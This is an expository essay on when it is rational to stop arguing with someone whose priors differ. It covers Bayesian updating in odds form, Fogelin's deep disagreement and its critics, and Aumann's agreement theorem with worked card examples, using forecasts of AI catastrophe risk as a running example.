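# When it is rational to stop arguing with someone whose priors differ radically

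## What does it mean to start from radically different priors?

Two people have different priors when they give a claim different probabilities before they consider a particular body of evidence about it. Two careful people may hear and understand the same arguments, finish no closer than they began, and then have to decide whether there is any point in continuing. Philosophers treat this as a puzzle about reasonable disagreement. Economists and statisticians treat it as a question about how beliefs respond to information, which they analyze with Bayes' theorem, a formula from an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, published after his death, in 1764. The theorem also gives "radically different" a measurable meaning.

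### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. For odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what a person believes before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds describe what they believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

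The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses real mortality figures to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen American alive on January 1, 2000, died during the year. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive that day did, so the prior probability is 0.87%, or odds of roughly 1 to 114. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises the probability, because 57% of those who died were that old, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, which raises the odds to about 1 to 11 and gives a posterior probability of 8.2%.

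Population statistics supply the prior there, so people have little to argue about. Most serious disputes have no such statistics to draw on. For example, two people might disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The skeptic gives this a probability of 0.12% and the concerned researcher gives it 20%, which were the median final forecasts of the two camps in a 2023 project that had them argue for weeks. The skeptic's odds are about 1 to 832 and the concerned researcher's are 1 to 4, which is 208 times higher.

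Suppose new evidence arrives and both read it the same way, in the sense that both assign it the same likelihood ratio. Each multiplies by the same number, so the factor of 208 survives whatever the evidence is. The gap in percentage points behaves quite differently:

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Skeptic | Concerned researcher | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of their odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
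| 1 (no evidence yet) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 208 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 | 208 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 | 208 |
| 1/100 | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 | 208 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 is strong by most standards, and both people respond to it as they should. Yet an onlooker who tracks only the percentages sees them move from 20 points apart to 85, and may well conclude that one of them is being stubborn. The gap is widest, at 87 points, when the ratio is about 58 and the two are at 6.5% and 93.5%. At higher ratios it narrows, because the concerned researcher's probability can barely rise any further.

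Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence shifts everyone who interprets it the same way by the same distance. A factor of 208 is a little under eight doublings, so the skeptic would need about eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, to reach the concerned researcher's starting point. The same evidence would move the concerned researcher up by the same distance, to about 98%.

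*Notes to Bayes' Theorem* (Joyce, 2003) describes how to construct such a pair. The two people assign different probabilities to the claim itself, but the same probabilities to everything else given that the claim is true, and the same given that it is false. They therefore have the same likelihood ratios, but a given piece of evidence changes their odds by very different amounts. With a ratio of 100, the skeptic's odds rise by about 0.12 and the concerned researcher's by 24.75, which is again 208 times as much.

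If the concerned researcher and the skeptic know each other's priors and have seen the same evidence, each can calculate the other's current belief without asking. *Slow persuasion* (2019), an economic model in which one party controls what another learns, uses this fact to simplify its mathematics by deriving the second party's belief from the first party's belief and the two priors. So when the researcher announces "I am now at 96.2%", the skeptic, at 10.7%, learns nothing from it. Only new evidence, or a new way of looking at the old evidence, could change either one's belief.

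### Four things that look like different priors

The calculation assumed that the pair differ only in their starting probabilities. Real people who report 0.12% and 20% may differ for other reasons, some of which are much easier to address.

People who disagree may simply have different information. Many economists have assumed that this explains all disagreement. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* calls this assumption the Harsányi doctrine, which holds that without information everyone would assign the same probabilities, so any differences must come from what people have learned. On that view, people can resolve a disagreement by sharing what they know. But Wei Dai points out in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* that two honest people with the same priors may keep disagreeing only because they would have to exchange an impractical amount of information to agree.

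It can be hard to tell whether two people have different priors or only different experiences. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2004) asks where a difference in priors could have come from. For any influence, such as a friend or a kindergarten teacher, we can ask whether the two people agreed before it. If they did, the apparent difference in priors was a difference in experience. Tracing influences back this way ends at conception, with genes, and anyone who would have held the opposite view with other genes needs to explain why their present view deserves trust. The argument is a good reason to be humble about one's own prior. It is a weaker reason to drop the distinction between priors and experience, because experience that a person cannot put into words, or could not pass on in less than a lifetime, works in a conversation just as a prior does.

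Hearing someone's number does not reveal which of the two lies behind it. In a model by Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, each person estimates an unknown quantity by averaging a prior guess μ with a private signal x:

announced estimate = αμ + (1 − α)x

The weight α on the prior is larger when the signal is noisier. Suppose the prior and the signal get equal weight and someone announces 6. That person may have started at 10 and received a signal of 2, or the reverse. Listeners would like to learn from the signal and ignore the prior, but the announcement combines the two, so it helps to ask for the reasons as well as the number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

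People with the same prior can also interpret the same evidence differently. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes two policymakers who both give three possible outcomes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A scientific panel then reports that the true probabilities are either 30%, 37.5% and 32.5%, or 33.5%, 40.5% and 26%. Each policymaker adopts whichever set is closer to their shared prior, but they measure closeness by different formulas, so they choose different sets.

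Sometimes people disagree only because they understand words differently. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) shows that people with a common prior can disagree openly and indefinitely if a sentence is true as one of them understands it and false as the other does. If the skeptic takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction and the concerned researcher also includes a permanent collapse, part of the factor of 208 comes from vocabulary, and they should find out how much before arguing about the rest. At the other extreme, people disagree about what counts as evidence, which philosophers call deep disagreement.

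Strictly speaking, a complete Bayesian prior would cover all of this. Aaronson notes that people who shared one would also agree on how probable each interpretation of an ambiguous sentence is, and on how to weigh each kind of evidence. Readings of evidence are still worth separating from starting probabilities, because a simple check can distinguish them. If the concerned researcher and the skeptic read a piece of evidence alike, their odds differ by a factor of 208 both before and after it. If the researcher instead gives it a likelihood ratio of 100 and the skeptic gives it a ratio of 2, they end at 96.2% and 0.24%, and their odds now differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A growing factor suggests that they should discuss that piece of evidence, because they have a definite disagreement about it.

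The check is often impossible to run outside a worked example. Sethi and Yildiz cite surveys from the murder trial of O. J. Simpson, in which 54% of white respondents and 10% of Black respondents thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty at jury selection. By the end of closing arguments, the figures were 70% and 12%, so the gap had grown from 44 to 58 points over a trial that the whole country could follow. But the surveys give only shares of people, not individual probabilities, and different priors could explain the widening as well as different readings of the testimony could.

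The remaining source of confusion is values, which are easy to mix up with beliefs in a dispute about what to do. Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily accept that people have personal utilities but are so reluctant to accept that they have personal probabilities. Suppose a precaution would prevent the catastrophe and is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds its cost divided by the harm it would avert. Someone who puts the harm at 10,000 times the cost will want the precaution whether the probability is 0.12% or 20%, while someone who puts it at three times the cost will refuse it in both cases. Two people who agree about the probability can therefore take opposite sides, and no evidence about AI would bring them together. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts each camp's premises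 into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and only the moral premises concern values in this sense.

### What stopping means, and why the purpose matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines argumentation as producing and exchanging reasons to support, defend or challenge a position, especially where there is doubt or disagreement. To stop arguing is to end that exchange. A skeptic who stops concedes nothing and may still assign the same probability of 0.12%. Both people can continue to inquire by reading and running experiments, and can cooperate on a project they both think worthwhile.

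Stopping an argument also differs from reaching a conclusion. Hample, Paglieri and Na, in *The costs and benefits of arguing*, draw on a theory that divides a critical discussion into four stages: people discover that they disagree, settle how to pursue the matter, argue, and conclude. Someone can stop during the arguing stage without reaching the last one. Paglieri (2013), in *Choosing to argue*, treats starting, conducting and ending an argument as separate decisions, so a good reason to start is not by itself a reason to continue.

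Whether to continue an argument depends on its purpose. People argue to learn, to persuade, to make a joint decision, or to inform an audience, and they can finish with one of these purposes when they have barely started on another.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2010), in *Why argue?*, observe that the downsides of arguing grow with every hour, while how the benefits change depends on the purpose. In an inquiry, more discussion tends to bring more understanding, even if nobody switches sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether their beliefs had shifted. About 34% said they had, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated, often because they had come away with a better idea of when each theory holds. Our skeptic might likewise learn a good deal about AI from the concerned researcher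 and still end up a factor of 208 away.

Continuing to argue is harder to justify when the goal is persuasion. The concerned researcher's gain from convincing the skeptic is the same after one hour as after ten, so each further hour only lowers the net return. Even bringing the skeptic to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208. If the concerned researcher has no evidence that strong, repeating weaker evidence will not make up the difference.

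A joint decision may need far less. Suppose the two must choose whether to fund a safety measure that both consider worthwhile if the probability is above 5%. At 0.12% and 20%, they disagree about funding it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 moves them to 10.7% and 96.2%. They are now further apart in percentage points than when they began, but both favor the measure, so they can stop arguing. They could also have stopped if the ratio had been 1/100, because both would have fallen below 5%.

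An audience changes the calculation again, because listeners have their own priors. A listener who starts at 5% and accepts the evidence at a likelihood ratio of 100 moves to 84%, whether or not either speaker changes their mind. An exchange that has become useless to both speakers can still help the audience, as long as it brings out evidence they have not heard.

Two people in a conversation may have different purposes, and they seldom say what those purposes are. If the skeptic came to learn and the concerned researcher came to persuade, the skeptic may have heard everything new by the end of the first evening, when the researcher feels he has barely started persuading.

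## Are some disagreements beyond the reach of argument?

As long as the skeptic and the concerned researcher interpret the evidence the same way, enough of it would convince them both. A deep disagreement may be harder to resolve, because the people in it differ about the standards for settling a dispute. The most pessimistic philosophers think argument cannot resolve such a disagreement.

### Fogelin's argument

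The American philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced the term "deep disagreement" in 1985. His essay *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, reprinted in 2005, describes two people running errands. One suggests picking up the fish last, and the other prefers to leave the supermarket until last so that the ice cream does not melt. Reasons this short can settle the matter because the two people already share so much. They know the same roads, and both like fish fresh and ice cream frozen.

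Fogelin calls an exchange normal when the people in it share many beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for resolving disagreements. If two baseball fans disagree about which player hit more triples last year, they can check the record book. But if one of them distrusted record books in general, the other would have no evidence to cite that the first would accept.

Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, set out the core of the argument in three steps:

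1. Argument can succeed only if the participants share a background of beliefs, values and procedures for settling disputes.
2. In a deep disagreement, the participants have no such background.
3. Therefore, argument cannot succeed in a deep disagreement.

Fogelin supports the first premise by observing how people criticize each other's arguments. To call someone pig-headed is to accuse them of ignoring reasons whose force they would recognize if they had less at stake. The charge makes sense only if both people accept those reasons. Fogelin thinks the same is true of "biased", and of the language of argument generally.

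The second premise depends on what makes a disagreement deep. For Fogelin, a disagreement is deep when it involves a clash of "framework propositions", the principles that people normally reason from but seldom examine. Anger and stubbornness do not make a disagreement deep. Two people can be unbiased, consistent and careful and still clash in this way, and neither correcting each other's mistakes nor agreeing on the facts ends the disagreement.

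Fogelin's examples are abortion and affirmative action quotas. Two people can agree about when a fetus develops a heartbeat, and even that human life is sacred, yet disagree about whether the fetus has the moral status of a person. Opponents of quotas object that they benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that the white majority, as a group, owes something to the black minority, as a group. Both sides can accept the same history and statistics but disagree about whether groups or only individuals can have moral claims, and Fogelin sees no way to settle that question.

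Fogelin doubts that people can resolve such disagreements by stating the underlying principle and arguing about it directly, because the principle is always tied to other beliefs. The belief that a fetus has a soul, for instance, belongs to a whole tradition of revelation and faith, whose parts support one another. Fogelin draws on *On Certainty*, a late work in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could give them reasons, Wittgenstein writes, but "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", as when missionaries convert people.

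Fogelin does not say that deep disagreements are common, or that they affect everything two people might discuss. Someone who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases. Fogelin also says that argument becomes impossible *to the extent* that shared background is missing, which is more cautious than the three-step version suggests.

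### What clashes in a deep disagreement?

Later philosophers have proposed two main ways to define a framework proposition more exactly, and a dispute about the age of the Earth illustrates both. A young-earth creationist believes, on the authority of the Bible, that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago. A geologist believes, largely because of radioactive decay in rocks, that it is about 4.5 billion years old.

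On one account, people in a deep disagreement have different hinge commitments. Wittgenstein compared certain convictions to door hinges because they have to stay fixed for us to question or doubt other things. Melchior (2024) lists some of his examples in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, such as the convictions that one has hands and that one has never been to the moon. Melchior also summarizes the view of Duncan Pritchard, a prominent hinge theorist, that every hinge expresses one overarching commitment, namely that our beliefs are not radically and fundamentally mistaken.

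*Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, identifies the creationist's hinge as the conviction that the Bible is the most reliable basis for general beliefs about humanity and the cosmos, a conviction the geologist does not share. If reasonable belief and doubt are possible only once some hinges are in place, nobody can reasonably believe or doubt the hinges themselves, and neither side can reason the other out of them.

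This account does not easily explain how anyone could argue about a hinge. Some theorists think hinges resemble rules and are neither true nor false. In that case the creationist and the geologist do not disagree about the Bible's reliability, because neither can be right or wrong about it. Others think a commitment is a hinge only within an inquiry that takes it for granted. In that case the Bible's reliability stops being a hinge as soon as the two start debating it, and their disagreement is no longer deep.

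Michael Lynch's account avoids these problems by looking at fundamental epistemic principles, which tell people which methods to trust. Melchior quotes four conditions that Lynch sets for a deep disagreement, and the creationist and the geologist seem to meet them:

- **They share a goal.** Both want to know the truth about the Earth's past.
- **Their principles compete.** One puts scripture first and the other puts physical measurement first, and the two methods give incompatible ages.
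- **Nothing else can arbitrate.** They accept no further principle that would settle the matter.
- **Each can defend their own principle only in a circle.** The creationist cites scripture in support of scripture, and the geologist relies on observation to show that observation is reliable.

In *Shared Grounds, Shifting Agreements*, Pérez Chico finds the same pattern in disputes about the origins of life, where each side's attempts to persuade presuppose a framework that the other rejects.

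The third condition is the hardest to establish. Creationists read thermometers and trust medical scans, so the geologist can start from the physical measurements they already accept. Pritchard recommends a similar approach to hinges. According to Melchior, he thinks people can look for shared beliefs and hinges and use them to change the wider set of beliefs, so that some less central hinges eventually change too.

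### Is an extreme prior the same thing as a hinge?

A hinge can look like a prior very close to 0 or 1, but the two respond to evidence differently. Suppose Ann thinks there is only a one in a million chance that the Earth is more than 10,000 years old, but accepts that a laboratory is 1,000 times as likely to report a great age if the Earth is that old as if it is not. Two such reports from independent methods bring her to about even odds, and a third brings her to about 1,000 to 1 in favor. Ben starts at 50%, but he thinks that laboratory dating reveals nothing about the distant past. For him every report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a hundred of them would leave him at 50%, even though his prior is far less extreme than Ann's.

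The prior most like a hinge is a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule can never move someone who is completely certain. They would have to give up the certainty before evidence could change their mind. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) describes how the philosopher Isaac Levi treats this as a separate step, called contraction, in which people remove a proposition from the set they take for granted. Even a prior of zero may not fully capture a hinge, since Wittgenstein's followers think that some certainties are never tested against evidence at all.

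A Bayesian could also describe Ben as having an extreme prior about whether laboratory dating works. If so, evidence about the method might change his mind. The geologist could offer to date timber from a building whose age they both know from written records. If Ben agrees that a correct answer would count in the method's favor, he has a low prior, but if he says that no result could count either way, he has something more like a hinge.

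By this test, the AI skeptic's 0.12% is only a prior. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 832 would bring the skeptic to even odds. Forecasters who argue about AI risk also differ in their broader worldviews, but a worldview can consist mostly of ordinary beliefs that evidence could change.

### Does suspending judgment resolve anything?

The best-known reply to Fogelin is that people can resolve a disagreement without establishing who is right. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, imagines two people who disagree about who won the 1955 World Series. Each cites an equally trustworthy encyclopedia, but the encyclopedias name different winners. Until they learn more, both should suspend judgment. This resolves their disagreement, because they no longer hold different beliefs, although it does not resolve the issue of who won the World Series.

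Feldman thinks that framework propositions are no different. The evidence about whether groups have moral claims must favor the proposition, count against it or be neutral, and in each case there is an attitude that both people should adopt. He then considers three ways to resist this conclusion:

- **The two people may have different evidence.** Feldman answers that even someone who cannot share a piece of evidence can report having it, and that the report has much the same force.
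- **The same evidence may permit more than one reasonable response.** In that case, Feldman says, each person should accept that the other's view is reasonable, and it becomes hard to say what they still disagree about.
- **Framework propositions may lie beyond rational assessment.** Then neither person has grounds for preferring their own, and both should suspend judgment.

His answer about private evidence is the least convincing. If the creationist reports a powerful religious experience, the geologist learns that the creationist had one, but can explain it in ways the creationist would reject.

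It is also unclear what suspending judgment would mean for people who think in probabilities. Feldman says they can resolve a disagreement by adopting the same degree of belief, but there are several natural ways to meet in the middle between 0.12% and 20%. The average is about 10%. The midpoint in terms of odds, where each person's odds move by the same factor, is about 1.7%. Both people would fund the safety measure above 5%, so they would fund it under the first method but not the second. Feldman would tell them to follow the evidence, but they disagree about what the evidence supports.

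Henderson objects that Feldman's notion of resolution is too weak to answer Fogelin. Suppose one person is certain that a claim is true and another is certain that it is false. If both give up their certainty, they agree only that the claim is either true or false, which tells them nothing. Henderson calls an argument productive only if it increases the relevant common ground between the parties. A *substantial* resolution would give them common ground on everything important to the issue. Feldman's kind of resolution could happen as soon as two people discover they disagree, before either has offered an argument, so it does not show that arguing achieves anything.

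Feldman does count suspending judgment as a kind of progress, because people learn that their earlier view rested on a principle they could not support. But Fogelin was asking whether argument can bring people to agree about abortion or quotas. On that question Henderson has the stronger argument, because Feldman explains what people should believe when the evidence runs out, but not whether more argument would help.

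### Learning from someone with a different framework

Even if argument fails, people may have other rational ways to reach agreement. In *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, Turner and Wright distinguish the modest claim that argument cannot resolve some disagreements from the radical claim that no rational method can. Fogelin conflates the two.

Turner and Wright defend the modest claim with an example from biology. Scientists draw on the chemistry of RNA, mutation rates and the fossil record to conclude that every living organism descends from a common ancestor that lived two or three billion years ago. An intelligent person without the training cannot evaluate this argument, and adding a few more sentences will not help, though a course of study might. Turner and Wright reject the radical claim because learning from courses, books and experience is rational. They are more critical of the way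 people often "work out their differences", as on an unruly jury, where good reasons mix with social pressure, veiled threats and bargaining.

This distinction is useful but limited in the case of the creationist and the geologist. The geologist can recommend a geology course and the creationist can recommend years of Bible study, but each may doubt that the other's course of study teaches anything true. Turner and Wright acknowledge that deep disagreements often extend to what counts as proper understanding.

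Others question whether the parties to a deep disagreement can lack a shared background. In *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, Godden and Brenner (2010) point out that people must understand each other to disagree at all. If two groups used a word so differently that they never agreed about what was relevant to it, we would conclude that they meant different things by it. Deep disagreements therefore arise between people who use a concept in partly the same way. For example, they might agree about what follows from a claim but not about what would count as evidence for it.

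People with *no* shared background could not have a deep disagreement, which is a serious problem for the second premise as Aikin and Talisse state it. It is less of a problem for Fogelin's own version, in which argument becomes harder as the shared background shrinks. Henderson likewise suggests reading Fogelin as saying that argument can become impossible in practice, even if possible in principle.

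Godden and Brenner compare an ordinary disagreement to a dispute about a measurement, and a deep one to a dispute about which measure to use. They find in Wittgenstein's own examples a way to resolve deep disagreements, which they call rational persuasion. It uses reasons and arguments to change how someone understands a concept, without claiming to prove anything, so it offers an alternative to the missionary's methods when proof is unavailable.

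### Should philosophers drop the concept?

Melchior thinks that the search for the true nature of deep disagreement is mistaken, because "deep disagreement" is a technical term that Fogelin defined for his own purposes. Philosophers can test a theory of knowledge against people's intuitions about who knows what, since "knowledge" is an everyday word, but they have no comparable intuitions to consult about deep disagreement. The term is also ambiguous. It can mean a disagreement that is very hard to resolve or a disagreement about a profound subject, and writers shift between the two meanings. Melchior proposes dropping the term and separately studying disagreements about hinges, disagreements about epistemic principles, and rationally irresolvable disagreements.

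David Hitchcock's objection is moral and began with a personal experience. In *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, Hitchcock (2020) recalls hearing Fogelin present the essay in 1983. Hitchcock then believed that abortion was wrong because the unborn child became a person with a right to life at some point in its development. He knew the facts of fetal development and was committed to human rights, as he assumed everyone else in the room was. Yet Fogelin attributed this position to a belief in immortal souls and offered it as an example of a view beyond the reach of argument. Hitchcock felt excluded from the people one reasons with. He concludes that diagnosing a deep disagreement and giving up on argument fails to respect the other person.

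Hitchcock's story also shows how easily such a diagnosis can go wrong. Fogelin admitted that he was unsure how well he had represented the anti-abortion position, and at least one person who held it did not recognize himself in the description. To reduce this risk, Hitchcock suggests asking someone who consults an oracle which experiences led them to trust it, what would make them trust it less, and whether they rely on physics instead for some subjects. If the dispute is about the temperature at which water boils, we could propose an experiment with a thermometer, and even ask the oracle to approve it first.

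### Can anyone tell in advance that a disagreement is deep?

To avoid a futile argument, a person would need to recognize a deep disagreement early. In *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, Adams doubts that this is possible. Adams, who advises hospitals on ethical disputes, discusses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who suffered severe brain damage at 26. Her husband wanted her feeding tube removed, but her parents wanted it kept in.

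Adams does not think the family's disagreement about what Schiavo would have wanted was deep. Everyone agreed that her wishes mattered and roughly what would count as evidence of them, but she had left no written instructions. The dispute about whether removing a feeding tube is always wrong looks deeper. Yet even there, both sides might accept that the patient's best interests should decide, and nobody can know beforehand whether that or another shared belief will lead them to agreement. Adams concludes that people can discover that a disagreement is deep only by arguing as though it were not. Hitchcock goes further, saying they can never discover it because they can never be sure they have run out of arguments.

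Kiš (2025), in *Frustrated and Aware*, replies that finding out this way can be harmful. People tend to assume that they see the world objectively, so they often blame an opponent's disagreement on bias or irrationality. An argument can then turn hostile and make a resolvable disagreement unresolvable. Kiš proposes frustration as an earlier warning. People trying to change someone's mind become frustrated when something blocks that goal, so the feeling is a sign that they cannot resolve the disagreement.

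Frustration is a reasonable prompt to pause, but it does not show what is wrong. Kiš calls any disagreement that people cannot resolve "deep", whatever the cause, which could include tiredness or drunkenness. A tired person should try again after resting, but the creationist and the geologist will still have different frameworks after a rest. Kiš also accepts that patient people may never feel frustrated. Others feel it only once the argument is under way, so it does not identify a deep disagreement in advance.

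Adams and Hitchcock are right that nobody can be certain a disagreement is beyond the reach of argument, but people can have good reasons to stop without that certainty. Both were objecting to replacing reasons with manipulation, which they take Fogelin to recommend, although Hitchcock admits that Fogelin's text is unclear. Someone who simply ends the conversation is not manipulating anyone. Adams himself stresses that hospitals have to make decisions before anyone can examine every belief the parties share.

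When the creationist and the geologist should stop arguing therefore depends on which of these views they accept. On Fogelin's view, they should stop arguing about the age of the Earth once each rejects everything the other could cite, but they can still argue about other things. Feldman would have them stop once they have compared their evidence and reached the attitude it supports, even if that is suspended judgment. Henderson's standard gives them a reason to continue as long as they keep finding relevant things to agree on. Turner and Wright's view gives them a reason to stop arguing and study instead, perhaps for years. Hitchcock's objection allows them to stop because they are tired or have other things to do, but not because they have decided that the other person cannot be reasoned with.

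## Why would ideal reasoners with the same prior always end up agreeing?

The creationist and the geologist don't share a standard of evidence, and the AI skeptic and the concerned researcher don't share a prior. Two people who shared both would have far less room to disagree. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if they also knew each other's opinions, in a demanding sense of "knew", they could not disagree at all.

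### What Aumann proved

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two have had quite different experiences and neither knows what evidence the other has seen.

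The result depends on several conditions:

- Both start from the same prior over the same set of possible situations.
- Both update by Bayes' rule, and this is common knowledge too.
- Their posteriors for the event are common knowledge.
- If they learn each other's posteriors by announcing them, they announce them honestly.

Assuming honesty is more plausible than it sounds, at least between people who are not competing. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) considers two people who each face a decision that depends only on whether the event happens. Someone who reported a false probability would distort the other person's replies and so learn less.

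### A proof with nine cards

Suppose a dealer draws one card at random from nine, numbered 1 to 9. Alice and Bob want to know the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. The dealer privately tells Alice whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and privately tells Bob whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. Both know these rules.

A person's information partition divides the possible situations into groups. The person knows which group contains the true situation but cannot tell which situation in that group is the true one.

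| | Groups | Probability of a 3 or 4, in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Bob | 1–4, 5–8, 9 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

Say the card is a 1. Alice's posterior is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2. Each can work out the other's posterior. Alice knows Bob must have heard "1–4", and Bob knows Alice is at 1/3 whether she heard "1–3" or "4–6". So they share a prior and know each other's posteriors, but still disagree.

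This does not contradict the theorem, because the posteriors are not yet common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the card could be a 4. If it were, Alice would have heard "4–6" and could not tell whether Bob's posterior was 1/2 or 0. So Bob does not know that Alice knows his posterior.

To find out what is common knowledge, we continue this reasoning until it adds no new cards. We start with Alice's group, 1–3, add every group of Bob's that overlaps it, then every group of Alice's that overlaps those, and so on. Here 1–3 brings in 1–4, which brings in 4–6, then 5–8, then 7–9. So it is common knowledge only that the dealer drew one of the nine cards.

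If Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every one of her groups inside this final set, since otherwise someone along the chain would be unsure of it. The set consists of whole groups of Alice's, so the event's probability across the set is an average of her posteriors in those groups. Those posteriors are all the same, so the average equals her posterior. The same reasoning applies to Bob. The common prior gives the event only one probability across the set, so Alice's and Bob's posteriors must be equal.

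We can check this by having the dealer announce that the card is 6 or lower. The probability of a 3 or 4 is then 1/3. Alice's posterior is 1/3 in both her remaining groups, so it is now common knowledge. Bob's posterior is 1/2 if the card is in 1–4 and 0 if it is a 5 or 6, and the weighted average is (4/6 × 1/2) + (2/6 × 0) = 1/3. His posterior can be above 1/3 in one group only because it would be below 1/3 in the other. If it were the same in both, it would have to be 1/3.

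### Announcing probabilities in turn

Aumann's theorem leaves open how two people would come to have common knowledge of their opinions. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) describe a procedure in which the two take turns announcing their current probabilities, without giving reasons, and each updates on what the other's number implies. If there are finitely many possible situations, they reach the same probability after finitely many rounds. Aaronson (2015) explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that while they disagree, announcements keep splitting the groups of situations that one of them can't tell apart. A finite number of situations allows only a finite number of splits, so the disagreement must end.

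With the card still a 1, the conversation goes as follows:

| Round | Announcement | Cards it publicly rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, since Alice would have said 0 |
| 2 | Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, since Bob would have said 0 |
| 3 | Alice: 1/3 | 4, since Alice would have said 1 |
| 4 | Bob: 1/3 | None |

The first two announcements matter because they make public a number that the listener had already worked out. Once Bob has ruled out 5 and 6, Alice would be certain that the card was a 4 if she had heard "4–6". So when she repeats "1/3", Bob learns that it is not a 4, and he drops to 1/3 as well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

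Bob moves the whole way and Alice does not move, so the two are not compromising. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong makes the same point with a coin that lands on its favored side 90% of the time and is equally likely to favor heads or tails. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one flip, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both think there is a 90% chance that the coin favors heads. When one announces this, the other moves to about 94%, because the announcement may reflect a second flip. If they were splitting the difference, they would have stayed at 90%.

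Exchanging probabilities can also leave people worse informed than exchanging evidence would. In another of the review's examples, two people each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the rolls match. Whatever they rolled, each puts the probability at 1/6, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although naming their rolls would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that they depend on exact coincidences. If the dice are slightly uneven, each roll leads to a slightly different probability, and the listener can work out the roll from it. But the listener then has to know that 17.0% means a six and 16.8% means a five, so for human beings it is much easier to name the roll.

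### How long would agreement take?

A finite conversation could still outlast the people having it. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson set out to show that this was the obstacle to agreement, and proved nearly the opposite. He asked only for approximate agreement, to within a margin ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of announcements needed is at most

1 / (δε²)

Two people need at most 64 announcements for a 75% chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points, at most 1,000 for a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 points, and at most a million for a 99% chance of agreeing to within one point. None of these figures depends on how much the two people know. But the chances are calculated from their shared prior, so the result shows only that both expect to agree when the conversation starts. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the result doesn't guarantee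 that they will agree.

As long as the two probably disagree by more than ε, each announcement will probably move one of them by about ε, in a direction that nobody could have predicted from the conversation so far. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, and a random walk with steps of size ε reaches one end of that range after about 1/ε² steps. To make this exact, Aaronson tracks the average square of each person's probability. While the disagreement lasts, each announcement raises the larger of the two averages by more than δε², and that average can never exceed 1.

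An exact probability might have endless decimal places, so counting messages could understate how much information is exchanged. Aaronson therefore also considered messages of only two bits. Alice says whether her estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an imaginary onlooker who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²). In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Cowen and Hanson summarize the result as about a thousand bits for a 10% margin and a 10% chance of failure. Their figure leaves out a constant of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. With the constant, the guaranteed limit is about three million two-bit messages, although many conversations would need far fewer.

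Working out what to announce is harder than announcing it. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe a possible situation, the prior has to cover 2^10,000 of them. Aaronson designed a procedure for people with limited computing power. It assumes they can evaluate the disputed quantity in any given situation and randomly sample situations that fit what either of them knows. They estimate their probabilities from samples and add random noise to their announcements, which hides small errors. Even a referee with unlimited computing power, who knew everything they knew and had the transcript, could hardly distinguish them from perfect Bayesians.

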